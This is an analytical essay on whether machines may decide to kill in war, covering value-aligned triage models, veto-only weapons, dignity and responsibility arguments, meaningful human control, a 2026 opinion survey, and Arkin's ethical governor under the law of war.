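For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (considering whether patients are to blame for their situation). When they described an attribute to open language models such as Llama 2 and asked them to choose between possible actions, the models' choices moved towards that attribute. Sampling several answers and combining them in a weighted vote improved the match further.

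The experiment is evidence that a fairly simple method can steer a model towards a stated value in written cases. A real casualty site is noisier and doesn't come with a written list of options. The experiment also measured agreement with an attribute, which does not show that a particular medic would trust the model or that more patients would live.

A more basic problem is that a machine matched to trusted people copies whatever they value. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A machine matched to a medic who thinks enemy soldiers deserve less care would consistently break that rule. Someone must therefore decide beforehand which human values are acceptable. DARPA's blind comparison cannot settle this, because the evaluators may share the medic's bias.

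Consent is also weaker in triage. The medic may agree to let the machine decide, but a patient who dies waiting usually hasn't agreed to anything. In that respect, triage is closer to the use of weapons than to Auto GCAS, although the machine harms nobody directly and the aim is to save every patient.

### Which conditions carry over to killing?

Delegation was easy to defend in the F-16 because several conditions held at the same time. Below, they are compared with the conditions in two uses of weapons from the previous section.

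| Condition | Auto GCAS | Ship's gun against a missile | Weapon that searches for vehicles or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Avoid the ground, using a stored map | Hit a fast object on a threatening course | Tell lawful targets from everything else nearby |
| Agreed goal | The pilot and the air force want the same thing | The whole crew wants the missile stopped | The people under attack oppose it |
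| No time for a person | A few seconds, and perhaps an unconscious pilot | Often less than a minute | Depends on the mission and on design choices |
| Cost of a false alarm | A needless climb, which the pilot can cancel | Wasted ammunition or, rarely, a crewed aircraft | A wrongful death |
| Consent | A briefing and a check before the flight | The crew's, but not that of anyone in the target | None from those under attack |

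A ship's defensive gun meets most of the conditions as long as its targets are missiles. Shooting down a missile saves the crew, just as Auto GCAS saves a pilot, so the conditions do not neatly separate rescue equipment from weapons.

Mountains don't try to avoid detection, but soldiers camouflage their vehicles and sometimes hide among civilians. A weapon that searches for vehicles or people may therefore do much worse against an enemy who has studied it than it did in tests. An error rate measured in 1,670 trials is a good guide to how the next pull-up will go, but a less reliable guide to how a weapon will perform in battle.

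False alarms matter even more, because the two kinds of machine differ in what happens if they don't act. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot will almost certainly die otherwise, so even an imperfect system can be well worth having. A searching weapon usually acts when nobody would die at once if it did nothing, and its mistakes are irreversible. There are exceptions, since a tank it doesn't attack may kill soldiers an hour later. But anyone who relies on such exceptions has to justify each one, whereas the pilot's need is clear in every rescue.

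The argument from lack of time applies only partly to weapons. No one intended the student pilot to lose consciousness, but an army that sends a weapon beyond radio range, or proposes more targets than people can properly review, has helped create the shortage of time. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the enemy creates much of the shortage through jamming and fast missiles, and that an army that refuses to respond in kind will lose. This is a good reply for a ship under attack, but a weaker one when the army using the weapons is the attacker and chose the pace of the operation.

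Consent is the simplest justification for delegating a decision to a machine, but it applies only to the pilot, who agrees to the delegation, and not to a weapon's target, who doesn't. The missing consent can't by itself rule out killing by machine, because it would then also rule out killing by soldiers, who don't ask the enemy for consent either. Defenders of the weapon therefore need another justification, for example that the law of war permits attacks on combatants. Opponents have to explain why it should matter whether a person or a machine chooses the target, and the best-known attempt is the objection that a machine's choice violates the target's dignity.

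Having control over a machine does not guarantee a good outcome either. Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, provided they set tight limits on it beforehand. He calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its user wanted, and compares it to a thermostat. Suppose I set my thermostat for my own comfort and forget that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and will fall ill in the cold. I am at fault, because I controlled the thermostat and overlooked my colleague's condition.

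This seems right about responsibility, and it explains why nobody thinks Auto GCAS is out of control merely because it acts without asking. But in Wood's example, the person who falls ill is a colleague who never touched the thermostat. A machine may do exactly what its user wants and still harm someone else, so even if a weapon extends a commander's will, the commander may have been wrong to use it. Wood also assumes that the people who develop and use the weapons are trying in good faith to obey the law.

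### A machine that may only refuse

If so many conditions fail when a machine starts an attack, perhaps a machine should only be able to stop one. Most demands for human control require a human decision before anyone may kill, but *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) points out that this decision need not be sufficient. The human and the machine could each have a veto, so the weapon would fire only if neither used it. Simple versions already exist, such as launch codes that prevent most people from firing a nuclear missile and some landmines that disarm themselves after a time. A future weapon might block a shot at a hospital marked on its map.

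A veto is appealing because it seems to have the same safe default as Auto GCAS, in that nobody gets shot when the machine steps in. If the school in Minab had been on a protected list that the weapons checked, a veto might have stopped the strike. The strike might equally have gone ahead, because the official target database still listed the building as part of a military base, and a veto that relied on the same wrong record would not have protected the school.

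The main objection, which Smith himself raises, is that a machine could fail to recognise a threat and leave a soldier unable to defend herself or others. For that soldier, a false alarm could do far more harm than a needless climb. "Do no harm" gives the designers no easy answer, because both firing and refusing to fire can kill the wrong person. Armed forces have long worried about this. Smith cites the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis's account that American bomber and missile commanders in the early Cold War resisted technical safeguards because they feared these might make the weapons harder to use in a conflict.

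The objection is strongest in close combat, where a soldier has to fire within a second or die. It is much weaker against a veto on planned strikes on fixed buildings, where a refusal would usually cause a delay while someone checks. Letting a second officer lift the veto after looking at recent images would address most of the objection. Smith suspects that people resist such limits partly because they overrate human discretion. He notes that cars generally lack alcohol locks and speed limiters, although these would save many lives and would rarely kill anyone if they failed.

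He also doubts that we can always distinguish blocking an attack from starting one. A cluster munition might split into smaller bombs over an area, each of which disables itself unless it detects a suitable vehicle. One can describe this as a human attack that the machine restricts, or as a set of attacks that the machine starts. Similarly, someone who launches the Harpy could claim to have attacked every radar in the area and left the weapon to spare the ones that don't match.

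A rule that allows machines to block a strike but not start one would therefore need to specify what a person must choose first. If a person has picked a particular building and the machine can only call off the strike, the person has already chosen the target. But if a person has picked only an area of ten square kilometres, the machine selects the target by ruling out everything else in it.

Even a true veto may change how people behave. Smith warns that someone who expects the machine to stop unlawful attacks may be more willing to start one. Reported findings on Minab suggest this danger is real, since some staff had apparently counted on Maven to catch old intelligence. Having Auto GCAS on gives a pilot little reason to fly carelessly, because he would be the first to die if it failed, but an officer who approves strikes from a distant headquarters doesn't face that risk.

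## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

Suppose an army had an autonomous weapon that made no more mistakes than a good soldier. Nobody has shown that such a weapon exists, but imagining one sets aside every objection that better engineering could answer. Anyone who would still refuse to use the weapon must think that delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself.

Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, brought the question to the UN Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), he asked whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", and he called on every state to adopt a moratorium. The Independent quoted two of his reasons, that there might be no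 adequate way to hold anyone legally accountable and that "robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings". Parliaments could fix the first problem with new laws, but a law could not make a machine fit to hold that power if it is unfit.

### Dignity and respect

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gave an early and uncompromising answer. As the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots summarises his article, individuals and states have a duty, in peace as well as in war, not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force on its own. Kahn (2022), who calls this view "Prohibitionism", quotes his claim that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". The reasoning runs roughly like this:

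1. Killing a person is permissible only if whoever decides on it takes the value of that person's life into account.
2. Taking that value into account requires a grasp of what a life is and what its loss means.
3. A machine has no such grasp.
4. Therefore a machine may not decide to kill, even where a soldier in its place would be allowed to.

In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, Human Rights Watch states that its concerns about dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

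A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that killing in ordinary war often happens without any such regard. Gunners fire at a grid reference and never learn who was there. A mine kills whoever steps on it. A frightened conscript shoots at a shape in a doorway without first thinking about the man's life. If the first premise held for every killing, it would condemn most of what armies do. Pacifists can accept that, but most people who want to ban autonomous weapons are not pacifists, so they need a narrower premise.

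They might say that the capacity for regard is what matters, since the conscript could have held his fire. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man looked too much like a fellow creature. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* makes the general point that people can feel mercy and so can choose not to kill even when they are permitted to. Mercy is valuable, but it is hard to base a right on it. The man in the trench had no claim to Orwell's mercy, so it isn't clear that a weapon incapable of mercy would have wronged him. The gunner can't show this kind of mercy either, because he never sees the person he is firing at.

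Sharkey (2018) concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise dignity. That seems right about the argument as stated above, but a more careful version places the wrong in the relationship between the killer and the person killed.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, takes this version from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed "at him as a subject", and the other person should be able to recognise that it is directed at him. A soldier can meet this standard when he shoots at a machine-gunner because of what the gunner is doing, but not when he shoots the gunner's children to distract him. Sparrow observes that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in some sense nobody decides whether the target should live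 or die, so the relationship Nagel requires between attacker and target is missing.

Sparrow himself raises the best reply, which is to regard the robot as a tool. The relationship then holds between the officer who sends it and the people it kills. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does someone who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, who it will kill isn't yet settled. If respect is possible in those cases, it should be possible with a robot.

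Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which weakens the comparison with mines. But they did so mainly because mines go on killing civilians after a war, not because mines show disrespect for soldiers. Sparrow also points out that the more defenders praise a weapon for making complex decisions alone, the harder it becomes to believe that it merely transmits an officer's intention. Wood would answer that these machines don't decide anything and only execute processes that people have set. That is surely the better description of a Harpy matching radar signals against a library, but it is less convincing if nobody can say why the weapon chose one man over another.

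Even if the argument works, it does not cover every autonomous weapon. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* puts objections of principle ahead of arguments from consequences, yet still allows full autonomy for some defensive systems that attack objects. Using a ship's gun to destroy an incoming missile disrespects nobody. A weapon that targets tanks is a harder case for the objectors, because it selects an object but kills the crew. If the objection is that nobody considered the people who will die, it applies to the tank crew as much as to a soldier on foot.

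Sparrow's final position is more modest. He accepts that an officer may have a relationship with the people a robot kills, but thinks it is a disrespectful one because of what people generally take such a killing to express. He compares it to mutilating corpses, which is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead do not suffer and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. He argues that letting a robot kill someone treats that person like vermin, and that widespread public revulsion shows people already see it that way. Defenders object that the victim dies in the same way whether a Hellfire missile comes from a robot, a piloted drone or a helicopter. Sparrow replies that the robot, rather than the missile, counts as the weapon because it is what the officer launched.

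Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves answered Sparrow in a similarly titled article, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argue that there is no real difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. They also suggest that sending the machine can be consistent with respect if it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Sparrow could reply that a practice may insult people even if it spares more of them. But an insult that depends on convention seems a weak reason to accept more civilian deaths, and conventions can change once people get used to a weapon.

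*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, warns that people might get used to letting machines decide to kill. It argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise those who use them as well as those they kill, because authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. The officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets in Gaza fits this description well. But he was in the loop, so the danger isn't limited to weapons that act alone. The argument is also a prediction about how people will behave, which evidence could support or refute, so it doesn't show that the delegation is wrong in itself.

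### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Jenkins, Purves and Bradley Strawser proposed an objection that doesn't depend on anyone being insulted. Their premises are that a person who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the target threatens innocent people, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all. They conclude that a machine's killings would lack something morally important even if it always chose the targets that a good soldier would choose.

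According to Miller (2025), a machine cannot recognise innocence, duty or justice, so its designers have to give it substitutes that sensors can detect. His example is a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light-blue uniforms that aren't close to other bipeds. Miller doubts that such substitutes will ever match the judgment of a competent commander, but that is a claim about errors, and the imagined weapon makes no more errors than a human would. The remaining objection is that the weapon has no reasons of its own for its decisions, even when they are right.

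To explain why that matters, Purves and his colleagues appeal to how people feel about certain human soldiers. Suppose a racist enlists because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group, but obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Many people would be reluctant to send him into battle even if they were certain he would never break a rule.

The case shows less than it seems to. The racist repels people because he hates his victims, and perhaps because they suspect he will break the rules when nobody is watching. The machine hates nobody, and the thought experiment stipulates that it is reliable. A closer comparison would be a soldier who feels nothing and fights for the pay. Armies have always employed such soldiers, and few people think that each lawful shot they fire is therefore wrong.

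People accept that an act can be right even when it is done for a poor reason. A lifeguard who saves a swimmer only to impress a friend has still done the right thing, although he deserves less admiration. Auto GCAS saves pilots without any concern for them, and nobody considers the rescue defective. Purves and his colleagues therefore need to explain why motives matter so much more in killing than in saving. They could say that killing needs a justification, and that an agent has to act on it. The natural reply is that a commander can do so when she sends the weapon because the enemy's tanks are about to overrun a town, which is as good a moral reason as any gunner has.

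Her reason applies to the tanks in general, though, not to the particular tank the weapon finds. Whether this is enough depends on how tightly she has limited what the weapon may attack. If she knows that only the advancing tanks are in the area, her reason covers each of them. If she has sent the weapon across a province for a week, it may kill people she had no reason to believe anything about. The objection then has force, but only against loose delegation. In any case, Purves and his colleagues claim only that the machine's decisions are deficient in at least one respect, which is compatible with using it when enough lives are at stake.

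### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. It arises when someone is wrongfully harmed but nobody can fairly be held responsible. Makers and users are normally responsible for what a machine does because they control it. Matthias argued that this no longer holds when a machine keeps learning, because neither its maker nor its user can then predict what it will do.

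Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war by asking who is responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. He imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. His argument has three premises. First, an army may fight only in ways that leave someone responsible for wrongful deaths, because anything less shows contempt for the dead. Second, the candidates for that responsibility are the programmer, the commander and the machine. Third, none of them can fairly be blamed. If all three premises are true, it is wrong to use the weapon.

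The programmer is to blame if she was careless. But she may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the system kept learning from experience after she handed it over, its choices reflect things she never saw. Sparrow compares blaming her with blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

Commanders accept responsibility for weapons that can go astray, such as artillery that sometimes lands short. But in those cases the commander chose the target and the shell missed it, whereas Sparrow's aircraft chose its own target and hit it. Sparrow thinks that the more truly a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice.

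Finally, Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer. An army could dismantle it, but that would not punish it or give the families of the dead anything they could recognise as justice.

Sparrow's argument is weakest where it excuses the commander. Miller, citing the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, argues that people who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same knowledge share the responsibility. On this view, the unpredictability that Sparrow thought excused these people is a reason to blame them. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose beside a playground can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which child it would bite. Wood similarly argues that a man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is criminally negligent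 in how he uses it.

An army that launches 1,000 attacks with weapons that pick a wrong target once in 100 attacks should expect about ten wrongful strikes. No one can predict which strikes they will be, but whoever approved the programme could predict that there would be some, and is answerable for deciding that this was acceptable.

The case is harder for critics of the gap if using the weapon really was acceptable. Suppose everyone tested it properly, the risk was small and the military need was great, and it still bombed the surrendering column. Blaming anyone seems unfair, so the gap reappears. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller denied that such a gap makes the weapon impermissible. Engineers build bridges to a tolerable rate of failure. If a bridge meets the standard and still collapses, perhaps nobody is to blame, but no one concludes that building bridges is wrong. On their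 view, the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians. Governments would have to set the tolerable rate of failure and enforce it.

The analogy with bridges is imperfect, because people who live near a bridge usually benefit from it, while civilians near a foreign army's target may gain nothing. Defenders sometimes say that these civilians would prefer accurate robots to nervous young soldiers. Sparrow rejects this as coerced consent, because the attacker is responsible for both of the threats they must choose between. He also objects to judging robots by comparison with soldiers, since a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others usually kill three. That is true of negligence, but Simpson and Müller are discussing the errors that remain when nobody has been negligent, which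 human soldiers also make. If a good soldier honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter, there may be a terrible death and no one to blame. A machine that makes the same mistake no more often than soldiers do doesn't create a new kind of wrong.

Criminal responsibility is narrower than the moral blame discussed so far. Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, notes that a prosecutor has to prove intention to convict someone of a war crime. Some courts have accepted recklessness for certain crimes, but a commander who was only careless may be morally to blame and still escape conviction. Miller therefore thinks there is arguably no gap in moral responsibility but leaves room for a legal one. A legal gap is serious, but it can't show that killing by machine is wrong in itself, because legislators could close it, for example by making the reckless use of such weapons a crime.

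Compensation is a third matter. International law makes states responsible for what their armed forces do, whichever weapon they use. In practice this gives victims little. Davey quotes Asaro's remark that someone wrongly targeted by a system has "no real legal recourse", though the same is largely true of people wrongly targeted by soldiers. Asaro's more distinctive concern is that commanders feel less responsible as systems become less predictable. They may be wrong to feel that way, but a commander who doesn't expect to answer for a strike will probably take less care over it.

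### Two conditions for keeping control

A gap in responsibility is easier to prevent than to fill. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control that are meant to keep someone answerable, and Wood quotes and criticises both. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

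MCAS, the function that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX, failed the tracking condition badly. Everyone on board had reason to want the nose up, but the function kept responding to a faulty sensor. It is less clear whether MCAS also failed the tracing condition. The Lion Air pilots didn't know the function existed, but engineers at Boeing did, and the condition requires only one person to understand the system. If that person can be an engineer thousands of kilometres away who misjudged how pilots would react, the condition is too easy to meet. It should specify which people must understand the system, and when.

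Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail to track reasons, because they can't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires and aren't flexible enough to respond to everything that matters around them. Wood thinks this asks too much, since no law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and a rifle doesn't. An archer also doesn't lose meaningful control just because the wind blows. Wood wants people to take the relevant circumstances into account before they use the weapon. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. An officer who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night when farmers are indoors.

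The two sides are closer than they appear. Wood is right that hardly any weapon passes the tracking test if it applies to the weapon alone. But if the test covers the whole arrangement, including the officer and the limits she sets, then the anti-tank weapon does track the reason to spare farmers, because she chose the time and place of the attack with that reason in mind. The limits fail only when a new reason appears after launch. For example, if a tank crew climbs out with its hands up at midnight, everyone has a reason to stop, but limits set before launch can't take the surrender into account.

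The imagined weapon would detect the surrender, since it makes no more mistakes than a good soldier. For such a weapon, tracking adds little to requiring it to be reliable. Tracing adds a further requirement, because an army could use a perfectly reliable weapon without anyone understanding what it was doing or having asked whether it should be doing it.

### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

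The arguments above cover only one side. Strawser, who later co-wrote the objection about right reasons, argued in 2010 that commanders also have a duty not to expose their soldiers to needless risk. In his view, it is wrong to order someone into mortal danger if a good goal can be achieved equally well without doing so. Few people would send a technician to defuse a bomb by hand when a robot could do it just as well, and Strawser thought the same reasoning required armies to use remotely piloted aircraft where they could.

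The duty to protect soldiers applies only if the mission is justified and the safer method neither wrongs anyone else nor shifts the danger onto them. If the objections of principle to autonomous weapons succeed, the duty can't override them, because an army may not protect its soldiers by wronging other people. If the objections are weaker and only count against the weapons to some degree, saving a soldier's life is a strong reason to use them.

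In most missions that a remote pilot can fly, the duty is already satisfied while a person still decides, so it doesn't support giving the decision to the drone. The pilot may be sitting on another continent, and letting the drone choose its own targets makes her no safer.

The case for autonomy rests on situations where remote control fails. Sparrow, who opposes these weapons, lists several. Satellite links have limited bandwidth, and an enemy can jam them or destroy the satellites early in a war. Submarines have to stay silent before and during combat, which practically rules out a remote operator. Some air combat may become too fast for anyone to direct. In such cases the alternative to an autonomous weapon might be a crewed submarine or aircraft, whose crew could die. The duty then does favour autonomy, provided that the mission can't wait and there is no safer option in which a human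 decides. In Ukraine there sometimes is one, since both armies fly drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which jamming doesn't affect.

Sparrow also lists reasons unrelated to protecting soldiers, such as salaries, training costs and the boredom of long drone patrols. Armies may find these persuasive, but Strawser's duty doesn't support them. Protecting soldiers may also make a government more willing to go to war, because it doesn't expect its own people to die. This risk applies to piloted drones too.

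### Does it matter what people think?

Sparrow's claim about convention depends on how people regard these weapons. In 2016 he cited a survey that found strong hostility to robots allowed to kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides much broader evidence. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Quotas matched each sample to the country's internet users by age, gender and region.

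Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three involved lethal force and three did not, and in each group the AI's role ranged from giving advice to acting alone. Respondents separately rated their agreement with moral statements about autonomous weapons, also from 1 to 7. The table gives average answers from four of the countries.

| Use or statement | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
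|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
| AI-controlled defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.13 | 6.14 |

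In all nine countries, people were least willing to accept the system that kills without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. This is hard to reconcile with the bottom row, where people in the same samples agreed almost as strongly as the scale allowed that machines should never do this.

The wording probably explains some of the discrepancy. "Defence system" and "enemy units" may have made people think of something like an anti-missile gun. Jungherr and colleagues think ratings of an offensive weapon would probably follow people's moral principles more closely. Endorsing a principle is also easier than applying it. About a quarter of respondents in Germany, Italy and the UK, and a third in France, gave no rating for the autonomous system, while fewer than a tenth had no opinion on the principle.

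People's general views of AI predicted their answers better than their moral objections did. Average support for the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each additional point of belief that AI benefits society, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to overall support, though an unplanned analysis found that it went with lower ratings for the fully autonomous killing system. These are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show that liking AI causes people to accept its use in war.

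The results give mixed support to Sparrow's argument, which needs a shared understanding that killing by robot is degrading, similar to the one about corpses. The answers on principle suggest such an understanding, but the ratings of an actual system do not. Those ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points in Germany, France and the UK, so many people found the system quite appropriate and many others found it quite inappropriate. The survey had no question about whether the weapon shows disrespect, which is the subject of Sparrow's argument. Opinion may also have shifted since then, because nearly all the answers came in before the war on Iran and the strike on the school in Minab.

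The survey also did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, whose people have the most experience of these weapons. Most respondents were presumably picturing their own army's machines, not one hunting them. A democratic government has reason to take its voters' unease seriously, whatever its source. But if the argument from dignity is sound, letting a machine select and kill a soldier wrongs him even if every voter in the country that sent it approves.

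## Could a machine follow the law of war better than a soldier?

The previous section assumed a weapon that makes no more mistakes than a good soldier. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes that engineers could eventually build one that makes fewer, though he doesn't expect it to be perfect. He argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that soldiers often break the law of war for reasons that would not apply to a machine, so even an imperfect machine might save civilians.

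Soldiers who fear for their lives may shoot before they are sure of their target. Some want revenge for dead friends, and long combat wears down nearly everyone. In a 2006 survey by the Army Surgeon General's office, cited by Arkin, about 10 percent of American soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants. The survey covers self-reported blows and property damage, so it doesn't provide a rate of unlawful killing to compare with a machine's. It does support a link between anger and misconduct, although the angriest troops may also have served in the worst places.

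A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so a commander can make it hold fire until it has confirmed its target, even if the enemy destroys it first. It feels no anger and can quickly combine information from many sensors. It could also record what the soldiers around it do, which matters because 45 percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the marines surveyed did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

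Arkin adds that people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

The point about self-preservation supports any unmanned weapon, including one with a remote pilot, who is also out of danger. Arkin can answer that remote pilots still misjudge what they see, and he cites reports that faulted drone operators for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. But his argument mostly concerns crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative. Governments and commanders have also killed civilians as a matter of policy, to punish a population or drive it out. Arkin writes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but a machine doesn't need to share that thinking to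 carry out such orders, which soldiers sometimes refuse.

### The ethical governor

Arkin wants robots to be able to refuse as well. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, presented a prototype of software that can block a robot's own attacks. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and works roughly as follows:

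1. **Proposed action.** The robot's control software proposes to attack a target.
2. **Identification.** The governor checks whether the robot is certain enough of what the target is. If not, it blocks the attack, though the robot may move to get a better look.
3. **Prohibitions.** It checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. One violation is enough to block the attack.
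4. **Obligation.** It looks for a rule that positively requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack even if no prohibition applies.
5. **Collateral harm.** It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. It then compares that harm with the maximum allowed for a target of this military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5.
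6. **Permit or suppress.** If a combination passes, the robot fires. Otherwise the governor suppresses the attack and reports why.

The obligation check makes the governor stricter than the law of war, which allows attacks on combatants but doesn't require them. Changing the prohibitions that encode the law takes "two-key" permission, so an officer acting alone could not order a massacre by editing the list, though two officers who agreed to do so might be able to.

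The researchers tested the governor only in simulation, with hypothetical weapon data and a hypothetical table of tolerable harm. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. The rule protected only the place, so it would not have applied to a funeral in an ordinary field. In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, and allowed the strike even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

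These demonstrations show that the logic works as designed, but not that a robot could apply it in a real war, because the researchers assumed the robot could identify its targets accurately. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin called the work "baby-steps" and expected success "not soon and not easily". He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. Even then, he wanted such machines to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, in wars between states rather than against insurgents.

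### Distinction

Whether an attack on a person is lawful depends on the person's role and what they are doing at the time. According to *Targeting people* (2019) by Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, attackers may target members of a state's armed forces and members of armed groups who have a continuous combat function. Everyone else is a civilian and may be targeted only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Attackers may not target anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because of capture, surrender, unconsciousness, wounds or sickness.

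Examples in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) show how much a machine would have to perceive. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded man may lie still or wave his arms in pain. Some states regard a white flag as surrender and others only as a wish to talk. Whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy is a lawful target while doing so.

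The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably judge such context, because nobody can reduce it to a formula. This is persuasive against the ethical governor, whose rules are formulas that programmers write in advance, but less so against machine learning, which finds patterns in examples without anyone writing them down. A learning system might one day recognise surrender as well as a nervous conscript does, but people often can't tell what it has learned, whereas they can read the governor's rules. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate, and therefore already unlawful, if the way it works prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining what it does.

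Arkin could reply that a machine able to hold fire doesn't have to interpret every gesture, because it could attack only people who are shooting at that moment and treat everyone else as protected. Such a machine would spare most of the people in the ICRC's examples, but it would also forgo many lawful attacks. It would still need to notice when a gunman drops his weapon a second after his last shot. According to the ICRC, using swarms of weapons that can't recognise surrender or wounds might also violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

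Objects are easier to identify when they are military by nature. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature of an enemy submarine. But if enemy soldiers drive ordinary utility trucks, a weapon that targets those trucks may also attack civilians fleeing in similar ones.

### Proportionality

Software is well suited to estimating civilian harm, which is one part of the proportionality judgment. Given the blast radius and people's locations, it can predict casualties much faster than an officer can, and the governor did this for each release position it tried. But the ICRC notes that the estimate must also include foreseeable indirect harm. If a strike cuts off a hospital's electricity, for example, patients may die even though the blast never reached them.

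The military advantage is harder for a machine to assess, because it depends on the rest of the war. Suppose an enemy column has to cross a bridge to reach a battle. At eleven o'clock, destroying the bridge might justify a serious risk to the families living beside it. By two o'clock the column has crossed, and the bridge may no longer matter. A drone's camera could show the same empty bridge at both times. The governor took the target's importance as a number from 1 to 5, so it would keep using the eleven o'clock number until someone changed it. A commander could update it by radio, but the case for autonomous weapons is strongest where the radio link fails.

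Even with an up-to-date number, someone has to decide how much harm a given advantage can justify. The governor's table allowed "low" collateral damage for a target of importance 2 and "medium" for importance 3. The law provides no such scale. Human officers don't have one either, and two of them may judge the same strike differently. A table at least treats similar cases alike, and people can criticise it before anyone dies. But it can't account for a circumstance its designers left out.

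### Precautions

Besides verifying the target, attackers must choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Some of this suits machines. A drone can keep circling and watching without getting tired or afraid, and the governor's search for the least harmful release position is one such precaution. Calling off an attack is harder, because it may depend on noticing something nobody planned for. The ICRC argues that neither instructions issued beforehand nor a self-deactivation mechanism is enough to fulfil this duty.

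The duty to take precautions also affects the comparison with soldiers, because attackers have to consider the other weapons and methods they could feasibly use. An autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than an infantry platoon, but if a piloted drone could do the job and its pilot could abort the strike, the rules may still require the commander to use the drone.

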